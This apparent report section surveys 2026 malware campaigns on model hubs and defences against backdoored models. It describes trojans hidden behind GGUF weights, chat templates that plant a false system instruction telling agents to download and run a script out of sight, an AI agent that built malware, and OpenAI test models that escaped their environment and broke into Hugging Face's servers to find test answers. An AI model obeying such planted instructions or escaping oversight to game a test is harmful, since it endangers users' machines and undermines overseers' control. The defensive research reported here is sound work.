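Several of the year's attackers did not supply a model. In May, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and published it in a repository with a similar name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a script in the repository that downloaded password-stealing software when a user ran it. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that these numbers, which a cautious user might check, were inflated.

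Pluto Security reported a longer campaign in October. According to Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, the campaign began in September and used 31 repositories under seven accounts. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of the language model Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics processors. If a user allowed the custom code to run, it installed hidden software that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

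The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no neural network. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed it because they covered known malware and dangerous file formats, not what the Python code would do. Pluto found the first wave only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. After Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts, another 19 repositories appeared within days.

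Unlike most of the others, this case includes some evidence of real victims. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from a single computing cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. The number of infected servers is unknown and could be far smaller than the number of downloads.

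ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's 24 November report on malicious models that an AI agent had built. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, published a fake Llama model whose files contained a program that steals passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and posted the agent's keys and a database password to Hugging Face. JFrog used this leak to work out how the attack was made, but could not identify the person directing the agent.

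Five hours later, the same account had a new name and a second fake model. This one had no weights, and the site showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the attack had reached anyone else.

### The malspark scan

In the largest search for malicious chat templates so far, on 26 November 2026, a security researcher who publishes as Düzgün covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. He ran the search for his malspark project and reported the results in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files.

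The scan read the templates without running them and looked for data hidden after the weights in GGUF files. It found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads between them by the next day. All five were offered as "uncensored" versions of language models, meaning versions altered to refuse fewer requests.

The larger campaign accounted for two of the models and 1,946 of the downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that a new account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected companies to release. The account uploaded its two real models on 22 and 24 November with ordinary chat templates. Each model file contained a trojan behind the weights, a malicious program that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take over the computer.

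Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file that its header lists, so they ignored the trojan and the models worked normally. On 26 November, the attacker replaced both templates. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that, if a user copied and ran it, would unpack the trojan from the model file and start it. Anyone who had downloaded a model before then had the trojan but not the instruction that would lead them to run it.

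An attacker who armed the templates later could get past a client who checked a template once and then accepted updates. A scan that read only templates would also have missed the attack if it had run two days earlier. Düzgün's scan could still have found the trojans then, because it also looked behind the weights.

The smaller campaign consisted of three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, advertised to computer security workers. If the user's message contained a very common two-word phrase, the template added a false system instruction telling any agent that could run commands to download a script and run it out of sight. This would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

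Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated much the same attack on agents in the laboratory earlier that year. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a program hidden behind the weights with a template armed later.

The "2400+ victims" in his title is misleading because, as he acknowledges in the text, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many who downloaded the models will never have run the command. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected, if any. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German news report, confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. It also found a copy of one model still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models. The copy's checksum matched the malicious file's, and the page showed 173 downloads.

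### What five in 3.27 million means

Düzgün found five malicious repositories out of 3,273,389, or about 1 in 650,000. Among repositories with GGUF files, the rate was about 1 in 45,000. These figures have no sampling error because he examined every public repository, but they cover only the two hiding places he searched. He did not look for backdoors in learned weights or for malicious custom code like that in the counterfeit Qwen2 models. He could also have missed a template whose wording disguised its purpose.

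The scan also covered only a single day, and hubs remove malicious repositories when someone reports them. All five models had been online for less than a week. If attackers upload such models at a steady rate and each typically stays online for seven days, a one-day scan would catch only about 1 in 52 of a year's uploads, and finding five would correspond to about 260 uploads a year.

Attackers probably began using malicious templates only recently. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a January 2026 study for the software company Splunk, looked for them in about 156,000 GGUF models and found none. This is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. Hodgkinson used software to pick out about 50 templates and examined only those, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 different templates three months later. He also downloaded only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file,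 so he would have missed a program stored after the weights. Still, both scans are consistent with a recent start.

The average is also a poor guide to the risk for a particular client. A firm that downloaded a model from the original developer's official account would not have encountered any of these five. Someone who searches for uncensored versions from unknown uploaders faces a higher risk than 1 in 45,000, though nobody has measured how much higher.

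### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

A client also depends on the hub to deliver the files that the publisher uploaded. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the test measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's solutions.

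Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that intruders had got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its servers. The same weakness endangers clients who load untrusted models. The company reported no evidence that the intruders had altered public models, datasets or applications. It also checked the software packages it distributes and found them clean.

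Later that month, Hugging Face published a longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the intruders obtained write permissions, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released. These findings depend on the records and machines the investigators examined. They make it unlikely that anyone received an altered model, but they cannot rule it out.

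The intruders wanted answers to a test and had no apparent reason to change anyone's model. But an attacker with similar access could replace a popular checkpoint under its publisher's name. Downloading only from reputable publishers would not protect clients from this, though they could detect the change if they had a trustworthy checksum from before the attack.

### Why the reports contain no weight backdoors

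The attackers in the 2026 cases put their malicious material in several places, but never in the learned weights.

| Case | Where the attack was | Reported downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | Pickle file | 108 |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, May | Separate script | About 244,000, possibly inflated |
| Fake Qwen2 models, September and October | Custom model code | Over 32,000 |
| AI agent's fake models, November | Custom model code, pickle files and a chat template | No known victim |
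| Uncensored models with a trojan, November | Data behind the weights and chat templates | 1,946 |
| Uncensored models aimed at agents, November | Chat templates | 482 |

None of the reports on these cases, or on the earlier scans, confirms that anyone has used a backdoor in learned weights against real victims. The word "backdoor" can suggest otherwise because some sources use it for other things. When The Next Web writes that JFrog and ReversingLabs found models with hidden backdoors in 2024, it means code that gives an attacker access to a computer. In the database that Nguyen and colleagues used, the "backdoor" category refers to altered architectures.

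One explanation is that attackers have easier options. A backdoor in the weights takes skill and computing power to plant, and the client may destroy it by fine-tuning. It gives the attacker control only over the model's answers, and usually only when a trigger reaches the model. To profit from that, the attacker has to know what the client uses the model for and be able to send inputs to it. An uploader on a public hub usually doesn't know who will download the model or why. Malicious code can steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency on any suitable computer, regardless of why its owner downloaded the model. Most of the counterfeit Qwen2 campaign's tens of thousands of downloads were of a repository that contained no model, so a sophisticated attack on the weights would have gained the attacker very little.

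The other explanation is that weight backdoors exist and nobody has noticed them. None of the hub scans searched for learned backdoors, and the proofs show that no efficient test could detect some of them. *Mind the Gap* shows how to hide one in a GGUF model, the kind of file people download most casually, so that the model behaves well at full precision and misbehaves after quantisation. Victims might also never suspect an attack. A miner slows down a server and a stolen password leads to a stolen account, but a bank whose backdoored model approves one bad loan would probably blame an ordinary error.

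How much the lack of reports reveals depends on how often such an attack would come to light. Suppose that $N$ weight backdoors are in use and that each has a probability $p$ of being discovered and reported, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no reports at all is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

Suppose each backdoor on a public model hub has an independent probability $p$ of being found and reported. With ten backdoors and $p=0.5$, the chance of no reports is about 0.1%, so the absence of reports would be strong evidence against there being that many. With $p=0.01$, the chance is 90% for ten backdoors and still 37% for a hundred.

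The value of $p$ is unknown, but it is probably above zero even for a backdoor that no test can detect, because attackers make mistakes that have nothing to do with the weights. Pluto found its campaign through forgotten backup files, and JFrog's AI agent published its own keys. An attacker who sold access to a weight backdoor, as Snoogle does in the loan example, would also have customers who might reveal it. If weight backdoors were as common on hubs as malicious code, one would probably have been discovered by now.

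The first explanation is therefore more convincing for criminals who upload models to a public hub and attack whoever downloads them, but it is much less convincing for an attacker with a particular target. A company that trains a model for a bank knows what the model will decide and who can apply for a loan, so it can use a backdoor in a way that an anonymous uploader can't. Hub scans provide no evidence about such cases, because the company delivers the model privately.

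In all six cases in the table, the attack arrived with the files that the client downloaded. Even without weight backdoors, these cases contradict the strong form of the honest-training assumption, which says that attacks come only through inputs after deployment.

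## Tests of the checks a model recipient can run

A client that does not control the whole pipeline can still search the finished model for a backdoor, verify the training, use the model in a way that stops triggers from working, or confirm who published the files.

### Searching image classifiers for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that researchers still use as a benchmark, needs the model's weights and a small set of correctly labelled images. It looks for a small change that gives every image the same label. A small sticker is enough to make a backdoored classifier label every image a speed-limit sign, while a clean classifier requires a large change to the images.

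For each category $t$, the program searches for the smallest patch that sends every image to that category:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x}\mathcal L\big(F((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1 .$$

The mask $m$ selects the pixels to replace, $p$ holds their new values, and the last term penalises large patches. The program then checks whether any category needs an unusually small patch. Suppose nine categories need patches of 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 84 and 90 pixels, and the tenth needs only 20. The median is 73.5 and the median distance from it is 7.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. Neural Cleanse flags the tenth category because it is 4.8 standard deviations below the median, beyond the threshold of 2.

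This check works only if the trigger is small and the same for every image. Some attacks warp the whole picture slightly, so no small patch reproduces them, and a signature trigger works on only one input. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* showed that a dishonest trainer can also hide a simple sticker-like trigger by making smaller adjustments to the model when training on the backdoored images. When those adjustments were a hundred times smaller than normal, about half of the backdoored models passed.

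Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on sets of ten backdoored models. The detectors found *BadNets*-type backdoors but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves the poisoned images' labels correct. Trigger searches also did about as well as chance against the Sparse PCA backdoors.

The same review covers defences of every kind, and its results suggest that published success rates are too optimistic. Over 73% of the 183 papers tested their defences on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, which are small, easy datasets. Only 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, including some on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. On ImageNet-1K, most defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the classifier,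 and several did not finish within ten hours.

Metasift was the only defence that held up on ImageNet-1K, where it cut attack success to under 1% with an average clean accuracy of about 71%. But it works on the training data before training starts, so someone who receives a finished model can't use it. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and some would probably do better with tuning.

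### Microsoft's scanner for language models

A language model has no short list of categories to try, and its trigger could be any text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ five-token triggers.

In February, a Microsoft team found a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs only the model's files and assumes no knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft describes three signals that it relies on:

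- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that an attacker used to plant the backdoor. Given only the markers that normally come before a user's message, they often reproduce those examples, trigger included.
- When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes much more predictable.
- Parts of the trigger or altered versions of it often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

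The scanner generates 510 texts from the model and looks for fragments that keep recurring. It places each fragment $x$ before a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. Leaving out the constants that balance its parts, the score is

$$L(x)=L_{\text{attention}}(x)+L_{\text{entropy}}(x)+L_{\text{divergence}}(x).$$

These terms measure how much attention goes from the rest of the prompt to the fragment, how unpredictable the answer is, and how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. All three should be low for a real trigger. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments changes the model's behaviour.

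Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence. In the other six, it made the model write insecure code.

| Model | Fixed sentence, backdoors found | Insecure code, backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
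| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | not tested |

The scanner found 88% of the fixed-sentence backdoors and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. Two earlier scanners did worse on the same models. On the twelve Llama models, for example, they found 77% and 42%.

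The number of models makes the results look more general than they are. All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger and sentence, so they are variations on a single backdoor. The last step also used one rule to recognise repetitive answers and another to recognise insecure code, so the researchers relied on some knowledge of how the model might misbehave. A backdoor that made an agent steal passwords would need its own rule.

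Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row. On a hub, a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per million clean models.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train the model to ignore close but inexact versions of the trigger. They also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as in the Sparse PCA construction, leaves no such examples for the model to repeat.

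### A backdoor that the model did not reveal

In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* whether text generated by a backdoored model would reveal its poisoned examples. Their model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They generated 512 texts from it without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book, and the question would not have activated the backdoor.

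This tested only the scanner's main premise. Haselhorst and colleagues limited each text to 30 tokens and used one sampling setting, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues used 510. The backdoors also differed in two ways that could explain the result. The Harry Potter trigger is a meaning that a user can express in many ways, so there is no fixed string to memorise. Only about 5% of the training examples contained it, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. A real attacker would have good reason to choose the lower share.

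Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, which requires a second model that the auditor trusts. The auditor trains the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's internal values on thousands of ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost never contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how much they disagree:

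$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|,$$

where $h_l(x)$ stands for a model's internal values at layer $l$. A high score suggests that the suspect is doing something the ordinary prompts did not reveal.

Prompts near the trigger also score highly, so the auditor does not have to guess the trigger itself. Of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first for the Harry Potter model, although none of the prompts in that group activated the backdoor. The method gave useful rankings for all eight backdoored models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion weights.

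It has several weaknesses as a check for clients:

- The result is a ranking of topics. Every model has a highest-ranking topic, including a clean one, and the study did not measure how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a clean model.
- The researchers deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would contain them.
- If the trigger is a meaningless string, no related topic exists. For two models of this kind, the ranking showed that someone had tampered with how they handle harmful requests but gave no clue to the trigger.
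- The trusted model should be a close relative of the suspect. When the researchers checked Qwen models against a Llama model, the rankings became much less accurate.

The study also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to resemble the trusted one. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that this attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But in one setting, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, a rate many attackers would accept. The Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st in that setting, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

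Triggers with a meaning are hard to find even when the auditor already knows what the model will do. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe tools that work back from the hidden behaviour to the circumstances that cause it. The tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Repeating the training elsewhere

A client that buys training can check the work as it happens. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* proposes hiring several providers and comparing their results. One provider trains the whole model in blocks of perhaps 2,000 steps and returns the weights after each block. For some randomly chosen blocks, the client sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers. Honest providers should return similar models, and one that plants a backdoor should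 stand out.

Models from honest providers still differ slightly, for instance because each provider shuffles the data differently. Comparing the weights directly proved risky because a dishonest provider could stay close to the honest weights by making smaller adjustments. The researchers therefore compare the models' behaviour with a measure called Zest, which hides parts of some reference images and records how each model's outputs change. The client finds the tightest cluster of distances between models, assumes that these are the honest pairs, and tests whether each provider belongs with them.

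The method assumes that some providers are honest, that the client knows roughly what share are honest, and that the dishonest ones do not work together. In the main experiments, eight simulated providers were honest and eight planted different backdoors. Over 15 runs, the method caught all 120 dishonest providers and wrongly accused one of the 120 honest ones. It therefore classified 99.6% of the 240 providers correctly, a figure the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as the share of malicious providers identified. When attackers who knew about Zest trained their models to look normal, the models moved closer to the honest cluster but did not reach it.

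The standard test needs about six honest providers to be right more than 95% of the time. A client with only three providers can give each the same job five times, but then all five copies from a dishonest provider may contain the same backdoor. The researchers found that the test still works if most of the copies come from honest providers.

The cost depends on how much of the training the client repeats. Let $T$ be the total number of steps, $k$ the length of a block, $m$ the number of repeated blocks and $n$ the number of providers. If a provider cheats in a single block,

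$$\Pr[\text{client repeats that block}]=\frac{mk}{T},\qquad \text{extra training steps}=mk(n-1).$$

In a training run of 45 blocks with eight providers, repeating nine blocks gives a 20% chance of covering a single backdoored block and adds 140% to the cost of training. Most backdoors need more than one block, because later training tends to erase them. If the provider had to cheat in ten of the 45 blocks, the client would repeat at least one of the ten about 92% of the time. The client could also always repeat the last block, since no later training would weaken a backdoor planted there.

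This check covers only what the providers do. In a test that started from a model that already had a backdoor, the method correctly cleared the providers that trained it honestly. A client who sends out a corrupted checkpoint or poisoned data would therefore get matching models from every provider, each with the same backdoor.

Zest also relies only on queries to the models, so it cannot reveal a black-box undetectable backdoor. Requiring a fixed architecture would prevent an attacker from adding a separate signature check, and comparing the weights as well might expose added noise. Zest works only for classifiers. It correctly identified all five providers in a test on news articles, but the researchers know of no suitable distance measure for models that generate text.

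### Proofs of training and shared random numbers

With verifiable delegation, a client needs only one provider and does not have to trust it. The provider returns the model with a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the training, and a provider that deviated from the agreed program or data has almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

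The proof must also cover the random numbers, since tampering with them can be enough to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three solutions: the client supplies the random numbers, the provider proves that it drew them correctly, or several parties generate them together.

The easiest option is for the client to supply the random numbers that training needs. The client can send just a short random seed, which a public pseudorandom generator expands into all the numbers. For the constructions that hide a backdoor in a first layer that training never changes, the client could supply the whole layer and check that it comes back unaltered, which requires no proof.

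If neither side trusts the other to choose the seed, they can use a coin-flipping protocol:

1. The client picks a random string $a$ and sends the provider a commitment to it. This works like a sealed envelope, because it hides $a$ but prevents the client from changing it later.
2. The provider picks a random string $b$ and sends it openly.
3. The client reveals $a$, and the provider checks it against the commitment.
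4. Both use $r=a\oplus b$ as the seed, which means that each bit of $b$ flips the matching bit of $a$ if it is 1 and leaves it alone if it is 0.

The seed $r$ is random if at least one party chose its string honestly. Without the commitment, the provider would see $a$ first and could pick $b$ to produce any seed it liked. A group of servers can generate a seed the same way with more strings, and one honest server is enough. In practice, the parties also need a rule for someone who refuses to reveal their committed string after seeing the others.

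The obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. In 2025, *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* called verified computing for deep learning "prohibitively expensive", though it gave no figures. A proof has to account for every arithmetic operation in the training, and one step can involve billions. If proving each step took a minute, proving the 90,000 steps of the small image model in the earlier example would take about two months. The same paper mentions secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can confirm which code is running inside them. A client who relies on these has to trust the processor's maker.

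A proof also doesn't show that the agreed data were clean, and it is no use to a client that lets the provider choose the training method.

### Making a backdoor useless without finding it

The proofs of undetectability rule out finding certain backdoors, but not disabling them. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one way to disable them when the model is in use. The client adds random noise to many copies of each input, classifies them and takes a majority vote. If the trigger is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the original and triggered inputs are almost the same, so the vote changes little.

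For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a trigger that shifts the input by a distance $r$, the share of copies voting for any answer can change by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. With $\sigma=5$ and $r=1$, this is 8 percentage points. If 80% of the noisy copies of a loan application lead to refusal, the trigger can't turn that into approval. With $r=10$, the limit is 68 points, which is more than enough.

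The client therefore needs to know how large the trigger could be. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how much noise the client will add can design a larger trigger. The client cannot keep adding more noise in response, because too much ruins the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

In the Random Fourier Features backdoor, noise large enough to hide the key would make the classifier useless, because random changes far smaller than the key already scramble the network's features. Noise would break the signature backdoor much more easily, although an attacker could add redundant bits to correct errors.

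In a later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for protection that does not depend on the size of the trigger. They show that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, provided that the correct answers follow a known type of mathematical rule. The approach uses random self-reducibility, a property that lets someone work out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones.

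A simple example uses strings of bits. Suppose the correct answer $f(x)$ is always 0 or 1 and follows the linear rule

$$f(x)=f(x\oplus r)\oplus f(r)\quad\text{for every } r.$$

To find $f(x)$, the client picks a random string $r$, queries the model on $x\oplus r$ and $r$, and combines the answers. Each query on its own is a uniformly random string, so a trigger in $x$ has no effect on either. If the model is right on 99% of random strings, the combined answer is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this five times and taking the majority answer brings the chance of error below 1 in 10,000, even if an attacker chose $x$.

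The method needs only the model's answers, so it makes no difference how well the attacker hid the backdoor in the weights. It also needs the correct answers to follow a simple kind of rule, and that requirement is much harder to meet. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* covers rules that are close to linear or polynomial, and functions that a few simple patterns largely describe. Nobody knows such a rule for whether a photograph shows a stop sign or whether an applicant will repay a loan. Where the rule is exactly linear, a client with enough accurate examples could usually work it out without buying a model.

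Other defences try to repair the weights. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for text that makes a language model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. They then disable the neurons most closely tied to that effect. In tests on six open models, disabling 0.1% of the neurons cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, for example from 70% to 3.5%. The models kept about 97% of their normal performance.

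This search looks for one kind of misbehaviour, answering harmful requests, so it may miss a backdoor that does something else. Other triggers may also still work, because Li and colleagues found that triggers could set off the backdoors they studied even when altered or moved to a different part of the prompt.

### Signatures and provenance records

A client can also check where a model came from. A publisher can digitally sign a checksum of all the model's files, and anyone with the verification key can confirm that the files have not changed since they were signed. This is more reliable than a plain checksum on the download page, because someone who takes over the page can replace both the model and its checksum.

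Signatures would have helped against some of the attacks on public hubs. The fake Privacy Filter could not have carried a valid signature from OpenAI. If intruders had used their access to Hugging Face's systems to replace a model, its signature would no longer have matched. A signature that covers the chat template would also reveal whether an intermediary had changed it. But signatures only help if clients check them, and Nguyen and colleagues found no such checks among the recurring patterns in code that loads flagged models.

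A signature identifies a model's publisher but doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors. A dishonest provider can sign a backdoored model, and so can an honest publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned text. The person who uploaded the "uncensored" models with a trojan could have signed both the harmless templates and the malicious ones that replaced them, and the signatures would have shown only that both came from the same unknown person. Signing also doesn't protect against someone who steals the publisher's key or an employee who tampers with the model before the company signs it.

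A provenance record goes further by listing the parent checkpoint, data, code and random seed the publisher used, along with each later conversion and an identifier for every file. When an intermediary quantises a model, the original signature no longer matches, so the intermediary has to add a signed entry for the conversion. With a complete record, a client that learns of a corrupted checkpoint can quickly check whether its own model descends from it.

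The record is still only a statement by the people who wrote it, so a provider that secretly added backdoored examples can leave them out. A client can check some entries independently. Ritch's method uses the weights to test whether a model came from its claimed parent, and a client with enough computing power can repeat a conversion or part of the training. A signed record also makes it harder for a publisher to deny what it claimed, which could matter if someone later discovers a backdoor.

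### Gaps at each control point

The table combines these checks with the earlier experiments' checks for code and shipped files. Several of the checks protect only clients who can set conditions before training, so someone who downloads a finished checkpoint has fewer options than the table lists.

| Control point | Checks that help | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering the data before training; scanning for memorised triggers afterwards | Poison in data the client supplies, which replicated training and proofs would reproduce; triggers that are meanings, not fixed strings |
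| Architecture and code | Writing the code or comparing it with the original; signed releases | A dishonest original author; a doctored compiler |
| Random numbers | Supplying the seed or flipping coins for it, then verifying its use | Any checkpoint trained before the client was involved |
| Optimisation | Replicated training; proofs of training | Providers that work together; training too large to prove; providers that choose the method themselves |
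| Finished weights | Trigger search; comparison with a trusted model; noise; signatures against later changes | White-box undetectable backdoors with large triggers; any backdoor already present when the publisher signed |
| Files shipped with them | Comparison with the original files; malware scans; signatures | A dishonest publisher; updates that the client accepts without checking again |
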